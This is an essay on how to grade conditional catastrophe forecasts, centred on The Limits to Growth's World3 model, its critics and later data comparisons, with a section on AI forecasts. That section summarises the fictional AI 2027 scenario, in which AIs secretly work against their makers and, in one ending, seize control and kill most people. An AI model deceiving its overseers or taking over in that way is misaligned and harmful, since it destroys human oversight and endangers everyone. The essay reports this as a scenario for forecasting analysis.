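# What the track record of past global catastrophe forecasts teaches AI risk forecasters

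## What a conditional catastrophe forecast says

A conditional forecast is a claim about what will happen, or how likely it is, if a stated condition holds. Many of the best-known warnings of global catastrophe since the 1960s took this form. Scientists warned of mass famine if population kept growing, of exhausted resources if industry kept growing, and of a dangerously warmer climate if people kept burning coal and oil. Researchers who warn of an AI catastrophe, meaning mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, usually attach conditions too, such as that companies keep racing each other or that no government slows them down.

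People tend to drop the condition when they repeat a warning. "If this continues, disaster follows" becomes "disaster will follow by such-and-such a year", and when that year passes without disaster, the forecast is judged a failure. The usual example is *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens. The library at Dartmouth, which hosts the text, summarizes the finding as environmental and economic collapse within a century if "business as usual" continued. That century runs to 2072, but by 2013 the book already had a reputation as a failed doomsday prophecy. Muehlhauser and Sinick (2013) started from that reputation in *Can we know what to do about AI?*, an email exchange between the director of an AI safety institute and a researcher working for him.

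The label is sometimes fair, because a forecaster can make an unconditional prediction and add the condition only after it fails. To tell these cases apart, readers need to check whether the original forecast was conditional.

### Prediction, projection, scenario, conditional forecast

Take a household that begins the year with $6,000 in savings and spends $500 a month more than it earns.

A projection calculates what would happen if certain assumptions held. For example, someone can calculate that their money will last twelve months at the current rate of spending without believing that the rate will continue.

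A conditional forecast also commits the speaker to a claim about how likely the outcome is if the condition holds. An example is "If they go on like this, there is a 90 percent chance that the account will be empty by the end of the year." The speaker still makes no claim about whether they will go on like this.

A scenario describes one possible course of events in detail. For example, the boiler breaks in March and costs $1,500, the landlord raises the rent by $250 a month in July, and the savings are gone by the end of August. Nobody expects exactly this to happen, but the scenario is useful for showing how trouble could unfold and which events would matter most.

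A prediction has no "if" in it: "the account will be empty by the end of the year." To say that responsibly, the speaker also has to judge whether the household will change its ways. A friend who knows that they always cut back when the balance gets low might predict that they will be fine, while fully accepting the 90 percent conditional forecast. The two fit together by a standard rule of probability. With D for the disaster and C for the condition,

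P(D) = P(D | C) × P(C) + P(D | not C) × P(not C).

Suppose the friend thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the overspending continues, and a 5 percent chance that the account runs out of money even if the overspending stops. Then P(D) is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7, or about 30 percent. Someone who overlooks the "if" and takes the forecast to be 90 percent would overestimate that probability by about a factor of three.

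Climate scientists have written such distinctions into their glossaries. *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, says that a projection becomes a forecast or prediction when someone calls it "most likely". It defines a scenario as a coherent and plausible description of a possible future, and states that a scenario is not a forecast. CEOS's *Climate Projection*, a glossary entry from an international committee on Earth-observing satellites, adds that projections rest on assumptions about society and technology "that may or may not be realised". A climate prediction starts from the actual state of the climate and estimates how it will actually evolve over seasons or decades, according to IPCC wording reproduced in CPUC's *Reference sheet of climate adaptation terms*,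 from California's utilities regulator.

Hardly anyone outside climate science keeps to this usage. Even within the field, whether a graph is a projection or a prediction depends on what its author is willing to endorse, so the same graph can be called a projection in a technical appendix and a prediction in the press release.

### How a forecast catastrophe can fail to arrive

If the household still has money in the bank at the end of the year, there are four possible explanations. How well the forecaster did depends heavily on which one is correct.

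If the household cut its spending in May, the condition did not hold. The conditional forecast is then void, and nobody can grade it right or wrong. The warning itself can cause this. If the household cancelled its holiday because it saw the projection, the forecast was self-defeating. Sinick, summarising Nate Silver's book on prediction for the email thread, gives the example of disease outbreaks, since people who expect an outbreak take measures against it.

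Alternatively, the household may have carried on exactly as before and stayed afloat because of a tax refund that the forecaster had overlooked. In that case the model was wrong. This is easy to confuse with a failed condition, because in both cases the forecast balance differs from the actual one. MIRI's *How effectively can we plan for future decades* (2013), the institute's summary of Sinick's research, describes a historical forecast that combined a good model with poor inputs. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius worked out how much the Earth would warm for a given rise in carbon dioxide, with an equation that according to MIRI is still in use. But he badly underestimated how fast people would burn fossil fuels, so checking only whether he got the date of the warming right would not test his physics.

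A third possibility is that the forecast date has not arrived. The account still holds $2,000 at the end of August, but that doesn't prove the warning was alarmist. Nor does a balance that is on track give the forecast much support. Vipul Naik, whose comments Sinick passed on, observed that a model's predictions can be tame for the near future and bold for the distant future, so early success is weak evidence for the part people care about. This matters for any model that predicts decades of growth before a collapse.

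Finally, the event may have been only probable, not certain. If a forecast correctly gives households a 90 percent chance of running out of money, one in ten should still have money left. When the forecast probability is smaller, the event's absence is much weaker evidence against the forecast. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 10 percent chance, another gives it 1 percent, and nothing happens. The first gave that outcome a probability of 0.90 and the second gave it 0.99, so it favours the second forecaster by a factor of 1.1, which is almost no evidence.

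Forecasters can also use all four explanations as excuses. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tracked whether experts' conditional forecasts about world politics appeared to come true. His *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* examines how far the experts who got it wrong relied on what he calls "belief-system defenses". "The condition was never met" and "it is merely late" are sometimes true, so readers can't dismiss them automatically. These explanations deserve more credit when the forecaster wrote down the condition and the date beforehand, in terms an opponent could check.

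A forecaster can still be at fault when a forecast is void because its condition was never met. Someone who spends years publicising what will happen if a trend continues, when the trend was never likely to continue, has misled people about the danger even if every statement was correct.

### The past warnings

The most commonly cited forecasts differ in how clearly they stated their conditions. *The Limits to Growth* presented a set of scenarios produced by running a computer model called World3 under various assumptions, and several of them ended in collapse. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) warned of mass starvation as population outran the food supply, and Ehrlich gave dates much more freely. In a television interview from the late 1960s, which Muehlhauser and Sinick quote from an article in *The Nation*, he said without any condition that he expected "an utter breakdown of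 the capacity of the planet to support humanity" within fifteen years.

Forecasts of oil depletion go back to 1956, when the geologist M. King Hubbert used estimates of total recoverable oil to forecast when US production would peak. Later writers applied his method to the whole world. The ozone warning began in 1974, when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that if industry kept releasing the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, those gases would destroy part of the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Climate projections are the most explicitly conditional of the group, because the IPCC publishes separate results for each assumed path of emissions.

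### The AI forecasts

Some early AI forecasts were also conditional. Muehlhauser (2016), who checked the original sources of many old AI predictions, quotes a 1959 report in which the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that if a "really useful artificial brain" was built within the next hundred years, it would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5. Summarizing this as "Good predicted it for 1979" omits both the range and the condition. Muehlhauser found that other famous quotations had similarly lost their context. For example, Herbert Simon's 1960 forecast that machines would be capable of any human work within twenty years came from a passage about which jobs people would still do best.

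The best-known recent case is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. It follows, nearly month by month, a fictional American company called OpenBrain that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. China steals OpenBrain's leading model early in 2027. By March OpenBrain has AI that outdoes the best human programmers, and by December it has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Along the way, its researchers find signs that the AI is working against them, and a committee of company and government officials must decide whether to carry on.

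The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending they carry on, the AIs gradually come to run the economy and the military, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending the company pauses for a few months, moves to a safer design, and humans keep control. The scenario's outcome is therefore conditional on that choice. In AXRP's podcast episode *50* (2026), Lifland said the team wanted to show what success would look like and feared that a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were. They had also tried to write a good ending that left more than a few months to solve the problem, but could not make the geopolitics believable.

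On the Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo called *AI 2027* a "scenario forecast", meaning one of many possible futures and the one that seemed most likely to the team. The IPCC's definitions treat scenarios and forecasts as different things, but *AI 2027* states a goal of "predictive accuracy". Lifland told AXRP that the team wrote what they thought most likely on the large questions, such as the timing, whether the AI turns against its makers and how far the government steps in. They then filled in details they knew were individually improbable. He recalled giving perhaps 10 or 20 percent to the particular goals that the AIs end up with. Five independent details at even odds have only about a 3 percent chance of all coming true, so some details in a story this specific are almost certain to be wrong.

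Lifland pointed out that a scenario built by always choosing the likeliest next step will also contain too few dramatic events. If a dramatic event has a 3 percent chance of happening each month, the likeliest story for any given month leaves it out. But the chance of at least one such event over three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67 percent.

The year in the title needs the same care. It was the authors' mode, the single most likely year. The median, the year by which the event is 50 percent likely to have happened, can be much later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives Kokotajlo's April 2025 median for AI at the level of top human experts as 2028 and Lifland's as 2031. At the launch, Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that they kept the story in 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year and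 because moving it would be annoying. All of this was public, but the year in the title was easier to remember than a footnote about medians, so some of the later newspaper confusion was predictable.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) acknowledged a larger gap. It had never been clear whether the team's dates were for when AI milestones would actually arrive or for when they would arrive if only technical difficulty held them back. The supplementary material implied the former, but some of the authors had been assuming the latter. The team has now settled on dates "conditional on things going as fast as is technically feasible". This is an improvement, but it came more than a year after the forecast was published. If a government had halted AI development before then, nobody could have said whether the original forecast was wrong or did not apply.

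Other AI forecasts consist of a single number, such as a 10 percent chance that AI causes human extinction this century. Such a forecast looks unconditional and can hide a lot of disagreement. One person might think nobody will intervene and the danger is 10 percent. Another might put the danger at 50 percent without intervention and zero with it, but think intervention is 80 percent likely. Both would answer "10 percent", but they would give a government very different advice.

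The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is at the other extreme. "It" is superintelligence, which the book limits to a machine built with something like present techniques and present understanding. The title is a conditional with no date, no probability, and no view on whether anyone will build superintelligence, so years that pass without superintelligence or a catastrophe do not count against it. Critics can fairly reply that this gives them very little to check until someone builds superintelligence.

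### Sinick's notes on *The Limits to Growth*

People working on AI risk faced this problem early. In June 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asked Jonah Sinick to build the best case against the institute's mission by questioning whether anyone could know so far ahead what to do about AI, even if it arrives later this century. Sinick was to look at past attempts to foresee and shape events decades away. He announced the project in a forum post, also called *Can we know what to do about AI?*. Readers suggested further cases, including ozone, the year 2000 computer bug and a wager between Ehrlich and the economist Julian Simon.

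Sinick began with *The Limits to Growth* and what others had written about it. His first emails dismissed the book because its authors were all around thirty or younger, had little record of forecasting, and seemed to have missed Simon's point that when a resource grows scarce, its price rises and people find substitutes. He judged the book "a priori doomed to failure" and drew a lesson for AI, counting its apparent failure as evidence against MIRI, whose staff were similarly young. Sinick was ready to stop there, but Muehlhauser asked whether the analysis had in fact been wrong, and whether the authors had overlooked substitution or had reasons to think it would not help.

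So Sinick read most of the book, and on July 7 he changed his mind. "Both critics and advocates seem to have significantly misrepresented it," he wrote. He found few strong claims in it. The central one was the conditional claim that society will probably collapse by 2100 if exponential growth in resource use continues. He suspected that less careful writers on the same subject had damaged the book's reputation. His notes went up on the forum LessWrong later that month.

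This is one reader's judgement after a few weeks of part-time work for an institute with an interest in long-range warnings being taken seriously, though his brief was to argue the opposite side, and he had done so with some confidence before he opened the book. The fourth chapter of *The Limits to Growth* answers the objection about resource substitution. It argues that even with unlimited resources, exponential growth in their use would cause exponential growth in pollution unless someone curbed the pollution, and that removing each further share costs steeply more as pollution approaches zero. Whether that is enough to bring down an industrial society depends on how the book's World3 model links pollution to food, industry and population.

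## How the Limits to Growth model produces collapse

World3 divides the world into five sectors: population, food, industry, nonrenewable resources and pollution. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) describes about a hundred causal links among them. The team worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and expanded World2, a smaller model by Jay Forrester, a management professor there who had developed the modeling method to study companies and then cities. World3 runs from 1900 to 2100 in small steps, calculating each state of the world from the one before. The model is coarse, with one region, one average population, one resource that stands for every metal and fuel, and one class of long-lived pollutants.

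### Growth, limits and delays

Two reinforcing loops drive growth in the model. People have children, who later have children of their own, and factories make machines, some of which go into new factories. As long as births outnumber deaths and investment adds machines faster than they wear out, population and industry both grow exponentially, meaning by a percentage of their current size each year.

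Growth in the model eventually runs into limits. Farmland is finite, and the yield per hectare cannot exceed seven times its 1900 average. The stock of resources only shrinks, and miners need more equipment for each ton once the good deposits are gone. Natural processes can break down only a limited amount of pollution each year. The excess accumulates and eventually cuts harvests and shortens lives.

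Limits alone don't cause a collapse, since growth could slow gradually and level off beneath them. In World3, growth usually doesn't slow in time because the signals to slow down arrive late. A newborn takes about fifteen years to reach childbearing age, so a population can keep growing for up to 70 years after couples start having fewer than two children on average. Some carcinogens take 20 years to make people ill. Meadows and colleagues calculated what would happen if the world gradually phased out the pesticide DDT between 1970 and 2000. The amount in fish would keep rising for 11 years after the phase-out began and would not return to its 1970 level until 1995. They compare fast growth under such delays to driving blindfolded on a passenger's instructions, which is safe only at low speed.

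*A Synopsis*, Meadows, Randers and Meadows's summary of their 2004 update, traces every overshoot to a combination of rapid growth, a limit, and a delay or mistake in responding to that limit. A population that overshoots its limit can fall back and settle without collapsing. The fall is much worse when the overshoot destroys what the population lives on, as when deer without predators strip their range bare. World3 contains several ways for that to happen, including soil erosion and resource depletion.

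### The standard run, step by step

In the standard run, the relationships that held between 1900 and 1970 continue after 1970. Population rises from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 3.5 billion in 1970, while industrial output, food and services per person grow. In 1970 the world still has about 95 percent of its 1900 resources, enough for 250 years at the 1970 rate of use.

But the rate of use keeps growing. If it grows 4 percent a year, half of the original stock would be gone by about 2014 and three quarters by about 2023. Using the first 5 percent took seventy years, but going from half to three quarters would take about nine.

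This matters because mining takes more of the model's industrial capital as resources run low. Turner (2008), in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*, reports that extraction takes 5 percent of that capital until nearly half the resource stock is gone. The modellers kept the share flat up to that point to allow for better mining technology. It then climbs steeply, reaching 60 percent when a quarter of the stock remains.

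An example with round numbers shows how this affects growth. Suppose the world has 100 units of industrial capital. Each unit outside mining produces a third of a unit of output a year, industry reinvests 35 percent of that output, and 7 percent of all capital wears out each year. With 5 units in mining, the other 95 produce about 32 units of output. About 11 of these become new capital, 7 of which replace what wore out, so industry grows by about 4 percent a year. With 60 units in mining, the other 40 produce about 13 units of output, and less than 5 become new capital. Because 7 units still wear out, industry shrinks by more than 2 percent a year. Industry starts to shrink when mining's share of capital passes 40 percent, well before anything has run out.

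Once industry shrinks, farms and hospitals run short of the fertilizer, fuel and equipment they depend on. Population keeps rising for a while because there are already many young people and families are slow to change how many children they want. Then the lack of food and medical care raises the death rate, and population falls. Turner puts this collapse around the middle of the 21st century.

The 1972 book deliberately left its time axis vague, but its 1992 sequel, *Beyond the Limits*, gives a more exact sequence for a nearly identical model. *Lethal Model 2*, a critique by the Yale economist William Nordhaus (1992), reports that in the sequel's baseline, food per person peaks in 1994, industrial output per person around 2010, and population around 2035. By 2100, industrial output per person is at about 5 percent of its peak, and the population has fallen by more than half.

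### Why doubling the resources buys so little time

Nobody in 1972 knew how much metal and fuel the Earth held. *The Limits to Growth* acknowledged this and ran the model again with twice as much, but that did little to prevent the collapse.

If a stock would last S years at today's rate of use, and use grows at a rate r, the stock lasts

T = ln(1 + rS) / r years.

With r at 4 percent, a 250-year supply lasts 60 years, a 500-year supply lasts 76, and a 2,500-year supply lasts 115. Even an enormous discovery that doubles a large stock adds only ln 2 / 0.04, or about 17 years, which is the time yearly use takes to double.

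Meadows and colleagues got a similar result from a separate, more detailed model of a resource like chromium, in which the price rises as ore gets scarce and users economize or switch to other metals. Doubling the reserves still extended the period of use only from 125 years to 145.

The formula is correct, but it assumes that use keeps growing at the same rate until the stock is gone. If use grew by 1 percent a year instead of 4, doubling a 250-year supply would add 54 years. If use fell by half a percent a year, the original supply would never run out, because all future use would total only 200 years' worth at today's rate. So the size of the stock matters less than whether an economy can keep growing while using less of the resource, and the critics concentrated on that question.

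### Four runs compared

The Limits to Growth reports model runs under many different assumptions. Turner chose the standard run and two others, which he calls "comprehensive technology" and "stabilized world", to span the extremes. The table also includes the run with doubled resources.

| Run | What the authors changed | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Standard run | Nothing | Extraction absorbs industry's capital. Industry shrinks, then food and population. |
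| Doubled resources | Twice the resource stock | Industry grows for longer, and its pollution overwhelms natural absorption. Food production falls and the death rate jumps. |
| Comprehensive technology | Twice the resource stock. From 1975, a quarter of the resource use and pollution per unit of output, twice the crop yield, and birth control that always works | Growth lasts longer but stops before 2100, when eroded soil, scarce resources and pollution arrive together. |
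| Stabilized world | From 1975, similar savings in resources and pollution, plus two-child families, a ceiling on industrial output per person, longer-lasting equipment, soil care, and more capital for food and services | No collapse by 2100. Resources decline slowly. |

*The Limits to Growth* built up the comprehensive technology run one fix at a time. With the resource limit removed, pollution stopped growth. Cutting pollution per unit of output to a quarter then left the world short of farmland. Doubling crop yields solved that, but industry grew so much that pollution became a problem again. Perfect birth control, tried instead of higher yields, delayed the food crisis by about 20 years.

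Restraint alone didn't work either. Holding only population constant still let industry exhaust the resources. Holding industrial capital constant as well prevented the crash, but living standards slowly declined as ores got poorer. Only a mix of restraint and technology kept the model stable, and only if it started early. When the policies in the table's last row started in 2000 instead of 1975, food and resource shortages appeared before 2100. Resource use during the 25-year delay was about equal to total use from 1975 to 2100 under the early start.

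Meadows and colleagues concluded from these runs that technology can postpone the end of growth but can't remove the limits. That describes the runs accurately, but the runs are an unfair test of technology because every technical fix in the table happens only once. Cutting pollution per unit of output to a quarter offsets two doublings of output, or about 35 years of growth at 4 percent. After that, pollution is back where it was and still rising at 4 percent a year. If engineers instead cut pollution per unit by 4 percent every year, total pollution would never rise. Even the "unlimited" resources of the technology runs are twice the stock used at a quarter of the rate, an eightfold gain that 4 percent growth uses up in about 50 years.

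Nordhaus makes this point with a small model. Let P be the stock of a pollutant, Y the world's output, ν the pollution released per unit of output, and α the share of the pollutant that nature removes each year. Then

dP/dt = νY − αP.

If disaster strikes at some level P*, the most the world can safely produce forever is αP*/ν. If ν is fixed, this ceiling is fixed too, so a growing population must eventually get poorer. If ν keeps falling, the ceiling keeps rising. Nordhaus compares the book's "sensitivity runs", which test doubled stocks and similar changes, to pulling dead rabbits out of a hat after putting them in, because the runs never change the assumptions that make decline inevitable.

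### Nordhaus, Forrester and "measurement without data"

Nordhaus had been making such complaints since 1973, when he published a review of Forrester's World2 subtitled "Measurement Without Data". Ugo Bardi, a chemist who defends the model, retells the dispute in Resilience's *Why Economists Can’t Understand Complex Systems* (2018). World2 had 43 variables, and Nordhaus wrote that "not a single relationship or variable" came from actual data or empirical studies. For his main example, population, he plotted birth rates against national income for several countries and showed that they did not match the curve he took to be Forrester's assumption.

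Forrester replied in another journal that Nordhaus had misread the curve, which showed how living standards affect births if food, crowding and pollution stay the same. In the real data, those had changed too. When Forrester ran the whole model, its birth rates fell as income rose, roughly as they do in real countries.

Forrester seems to have been right about birth rates. His reply is a weaker answer to the charge in the subtitle, because a model can match the past using relationships that nobody has measured. Bardi says both World2 and World3 took their constants from historical data, but he grants that the published graphs don't show those data and that the modellers never did the rigorous fitting a physicist would expect. By 1992 Nordhaus had softened his criticism. He acknowledged that the World3 team had made some attempt to match equations to data, and he praised their documentation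 as unusually careful.

In an interview in Oltmans (1974), *On Growth*, Nordhaus extended the population criticism to World3, saying that it and Forrester's model both assume population grows faster as people get richer. World3 in fact assumes that richer people want fewer children, after a delay of a generation or two. Nordhaus did say that he was relying mainly on the book about Forrester's model, the only one of the two then generally available. His 1973 review was about Forrester's model, although readers may see it presented as a refutation of *The Limits to Growth*.

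### Fixed relationships, one resource and no prices

His other objections do apply to World3. One is that people in the model hardly adapt. World3 has no prices, so it leaves out the price rises that Julian Simon argued push people towards substitutes. Scarcity still has an effect, because mining takes capital away from everything else, but the model omits most of what people would do in response. Instead, resource use per person follows a fixed curve as incomes rise. The Limits to Growth set the curve so that developing countries would come to consume much as Americans did in 1970, when Americans used about seven times the world average. The 1992 version lowered the curve because the world was by then using fewer resources per unit of output.

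In their summary of the 2004 update, Meadows and colleagues answer that World3's assumptions favour markets. The model lets capital move almost without delay to where it is most needed, and it leaves out war, corruption and natural disasters. They add that markets and technology serve whatever goals a society has, and can speed up a collapse if those goals are short-sighted. These points are reasonable, but excessive optimism about corruption would not necessarily offset excessive pessimism about a resource such as copper.

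Lumping all resources into a single stock also makes the size of that stock hard to determine. Turner explains that it depends on how far industry can replace one material with another. If no replacement is possible, the scarcest material sets the limit, but if any material can replace any other, the limit is the sum of them all, which is vastly larger. The modellers had to choose a number somewhere in between, with no measurement to base it on. American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* notes that critics called World3 too crude because of this lumping, and also needlessly elaborate for showing that exponential growth can't last for ever.

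### Reruns with steady technical progress

A group at the University of Sussex obtained the models' technical documentation and published a book criticising them, *Models of Doom*, in 1973. *From The Limits to Growth to Greenhouse Gas Emissions Pathways* (Cassen and Cointe, 2022), a history of how such models treat technology, reports that both the Sussex group and Nordhaus reran the models with different rates of technical progress. Small changes in the rate altered the models' behaviour, and some removed the collapse. The Sussex group argued that the design made overshoot and collapse the typical result because it left no room for people to adapt. One member, the psychologist Marie Jahoda, said that the model needed "man" as an extra variable. The group also suspected that the modellers' politics had influenced the design.

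The World3 team replied in "Response to Sussex" that they had built technical change into every relationship in the model, but only with technologies that already existed or were known to be feasible. They deliberately left out others because they were uneasy about staking society's future on inventions nobody had made, with side effects nobody could assess. This is defensible as advice to a government, but it is a strong assumption for a forecast of the next hundred years, since it amounts to predicting that people will invent nothing important. The two sides were partly addressing different questions, since the World3 team was asking what it was safe to rely on while its critics were asking what was likely to happen.

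Nordhaus's 1992 paper shows how much progress it would take, at least in a very simple economy. He assumes that a tenth of all income goes to the owners of land and a tenth to the owners of natural resources. Population grows by 1 percent a year, and resource use falls by half a percent a year as the stock runs down. Living standards then rise only if general productivity grows faster than

0.2 × 1% + 0.1 × 0.5% = 0.25% a year.

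In Nordhaus's model, living standards rise only if productivity grows fast enough to offset two drags: more people sharing the same land and resources, and the depletion of those resources. Living standards decline for ever if productivity growth is just below that threshold and rise for ever if it is just above, so a modeller who sets technological progress to zero will always find decline. Nordhaus puts actual productivity growth in rich countries at 1 to 2 percent a year, several times the rate required in his model.

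Nordhaus's calculation also makes the crucial assumption that people can always replace scarce resources with labour and machines. If they can't, resources take a growing share of income as they get scarcer. At a resource share of 50 percent, with labour's share correspondingly smaller, the threshold would be 0.85 percent, close to the lower end of the historical range. Nordhaus acknowledges that a price system "can signal absolute scarcity but cannot prevent it", and that the pessimists' scenario could in principle happen. He thinks the dispute depends on facts that neither his model nor theirs can settle, such as how easily industry can substitute one input for another.

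Other critics kept World3's structure and varied its parameters. In 1976, P. J. Vermeulen and D. C. J. de Jongh reported that small changes to a few parameters could avert the collapse. Rodrigo Castro continued this criticism in 2012, arguing that it is premature to announce an imminent global collapse based on simulation models. This kind of criticism worries methodologists more than any single wrong number would, because nobody knows the average lifetime of the world's factories, or their output per dollar invested, to within a few percent.

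### The pattern and the date

Meadows and colleagues had a general answer to complaints about their numbers. They argued that wrong numbers in World3 could shift the date of a collapse without changing the pattern of growth, overshoot and decline. They compared this to throwing a ball into the air. Anyone knows that the ball will rise, slow down and fall, but saying where and when it will land takes precise measurements. They called their graphs predictions "only in the most limited sense of the word" and left the vertical scales off on purpose.

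Some of the model's numbers can be wrong without much effect on its results. Turner reports a test by the Limits to Growth team in which even large errors in the share of capital going to mining hardly changed the date when resource costs began to rise steeply, provided that resource use kept growing at about 4 percent a year. But changing the assumptions about technical progress in the reruns changed the pattern itself. Similarly, a ball thrown upward falls back only if it leaves the ground at less than about 11 kilometres a second, the Earth's escape velocity. Nordhaus argues that the world economy is already past the equivalent threshold, with technical progress fast enough to avoid collapse.

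*The Limits to Growth* was also less cautious than the ball comparison implies. It said that, without major change in the present system, growth would "certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". Its 1992 sequel, *Beyond the Limits*, added that overshoot and collapse had been by far the most frequent outcome in thousands of runs. But if all of those runs share the disputed assumption, the number of runs is no evidence for or against it.

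The modellers thought World3 was valid only up to the point where growth ends, because people would surely change their behaviour once incomes began to fall, and they had not tried to model how. By their own account, World3 gives some reason to expect growth to stop, but much less reason to expect the steep decline afterwards that made the book famous.

### Finding the assumption that generates the catastrophe

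Asking which assumption causes the collapse in a particular run, and what evidence supports it, is more useful than arguing about whether World3 as a whole is right. In the standard run, the collapse comes from assuming that mining's share of capital rises steeply and that resource use keeps growing. The modellers based the steep rise partly on real data about the cost of oil exploration in the United States, but these data cover only one fuel in one country.

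With doubled resources, the collapse depends on pollution, where the evidence was much weaker. The authors admitted that they had little global data on how pollution affects life expectancy. They sketched several possible curves and chose one in which ten times the 1970 level has almost no effect and a hundred times does great harm. They wrote "We have no idea" about whether natural systems could cope with ten times as much pollution. They found that other plausible curves left the overall pattern unchanged, but this shows only that the curve's exact shape matters little in the model.

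The result of the comprehensive technology run depends on the assumption that improvements come once and then stop. The record of steady productivity growth is evidence against that assumption, but it isn't conclusive, because an economy can become more productive without becoming cleaner. Nordhaus himself notes that if pollution is the binding limit, only progress that reduces pollution will help.

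The same search is worth doing on AI forecasts. *AI 2027* also centres on a reinforcing loop, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Progress accelerates if each advance speeds up research by more than the next advance gets harder to find, and slows down if it doesn't. A reader who wants to test the scenario should look for evidence on that point before arguing about the year.

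## The Limits to Growth scenarios against fifty years of data

The collapses in World3 come from assumptions that had little data to support them in 1972. But the model also produces curves for population, food and industry, which researchers can now compare with what happened. Three comparisons, from 2008, 2021 and 2023, found that the data matched at least one of the collapse scenarios fairly well. People who expect a collapse often cite these comparisons.

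### Measuring the fit

All three use an error measure with a long name, the normalized root mean square deviation (NRMSD). For each year, the researcher takes the gap between the model and the data and squares it. The NRMSD is the square root of the average squared gap, divided by the average of the data:

NRMSD = √(average of (model − data)²) / (average of data).

Suppose the data for three years are 90, 100 and 110, and the model gives 91, 105 and 117. The gaps are 1, 5 and 7, and their squares are 1, 25 and 49, which average 25. The square root of 25 is 5 and the data average 100, so the NRMSD is 5 percent.

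A second model that gives 97, 105 and 109 also scores 5 percent, because its gaps are 7, 5 and −1. Yet the first model is moving further from the data, while the second is levelling off. A low NRMSD can therefore hide the start of a divergence, which matters most in a test of a predicted collapse.

For this reason, the 2008 and 2021 studies also compare rates of change at the end of the data. In the example, the data rise by 10 in the last step. The first model rises by 12, which is 20 percent too fast, and the second by 4, which is 60 percent too slow. Both studies accept gaps of up to 20 percent in value and 50 percent in rate of change. These limits are judgements about how uncertain the data and the model are.

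### Turner: 1970 to 2000

For the 2008 comparison, Turner left out the years before 1970 because the modellers had tuned World3 to them. He scaled most of the data to equal the model's values in 1970, so he was testing whether each quantity had grown as much as the model projected. The table shows how far three of the 1972 scenarios were from the data by 2000. A plus sign means the scenario was too high.

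| Quantity in 2000 | Standard run | Comprehensive technology | Stabilized world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0% | 0% | −25% |
| Birth rate | +15% | +5% | −30% |
| Death rate | +40% | −10% | 0% |
| Food per person | −5% | +100% | +25% |
| Industrial output per person | +5% | +35% | +10% |
| Pollution | +15% | −55% | −55% |

The standard run fits best overall, with an NRMSD below 20 percent for everything except the death rate. But its perfect score on population is partly luck, because its overestimates of births and deaths nearly cancel. The world in 2000 had roughly 22 births and 9 deaths a year for every thousand people. An error of 15 percent in the birth rate adds about 3.3 births, and an error of 40 percent in the death rate adds about 3.6 deaths. The death rate error matters because population falls in the model's collapse through a rising death rate.

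The other two scenarios fit badly largely because they assume sweeping changes from 1975 that no government or industry made on that scale. Turner acknowledges that he was testing the scenarios as much as the model. The poor match shows that the world did not take those paths, but leaves open what would have happened if it had.

The standard run also matched Turner's data less closely on rates of change than on values. In 2000, the resource stock in the run was shrinking about two to five times as fast as he estimated from real data, and pollution was rising 80 percent too fast. Resource depletion triggers the collapse in that run, but Turner still concluded that the match gave "considerable but not complete confirmation" of overshoot and collapse.

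### Herrington: four scenarios, ten variables

Gaya Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* (2021) used the 2004 book's version of World3, which the modellers had revised and retuned with later data. She added the doubled-resources scenario and two variables, human welfare and the ecological footprint. She compared human welfare with the United Nations' Human Development Index. The ecological footprint is an estimate of how much people demand from nature relative to what it can supply.

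For each of the ten variables, Herrington gave a point to the scenario that fitted best, if it was within her limits. If several scenarios fitted equally well, each got a point. The standard run scored 4, doubled resources 6, comprehensive technology 7 and stabilized world 3, and for two variables no scenario was close enough. She had expected the standard run to score highest. That was the hypothesis in her master's thesis on the same comparison, Branderhorst (2020), *Update to Limits to Growth*, which she submitted under her maiden name with Turner as supervisor.

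The ranking of the scenarios is fragile. Herrington's figures imply that all four tied on deaths, pollution and resources, and those ties would account for every point the stabilized world scenario received. The comprehensive technology scenario beat the doubled resources scenario by one point, which it earned on human welfare. Its rate of change for that variable was off by 40 percent, within the 50 percent limit, while the doubled resources scenario's was off by 62 percent. Herrington warns that one more year of data could change such a result. The scenarios in this version of the model barely diverge before about 2020, and most of her data end before then.

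Her thesis also repeated the comparison with the 1972 version. The standard run scored 3 and comprehensive technology 4, whereas in Turner's 2014 update the standard run had scored 6 and comprehensive technology 3. The resource stock again fit poorly. The standard run had 27 to 45 percent less left than the five estimates she used.

The four scenarios in the 2021 article also tend to err in the same direction. All of them have fewer people, a higher death rate and less food per person than the world really had. The food gap is only 10 to 15 percent, well within Herrington's limit, but over the last five years of the comparison, food per person fell in every scenario and rose in reality. Industrial output per person had roughly stopped growing in the standard run, while the real figure was still rising. Five years is a short time, so this is only weak evidence against an early decline.

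### Nebel: retuning the model

Turner and Herrington tested existing scenarios, but Nebel, Kling and colleagues in Cologne searched for the parameter values that would make World3 fit the data best. In *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023), they used a program to adjust 35 parameters to match eight data series, most of them covering fifty years. The program tried 60 values for one parameter, kept the best, moved on to the next, and cycled through the parameters until the error stopped falling. The total error, a weighted combination of the eight NRMSDs, fell from 0.3318 for the standard run to 0.2719.

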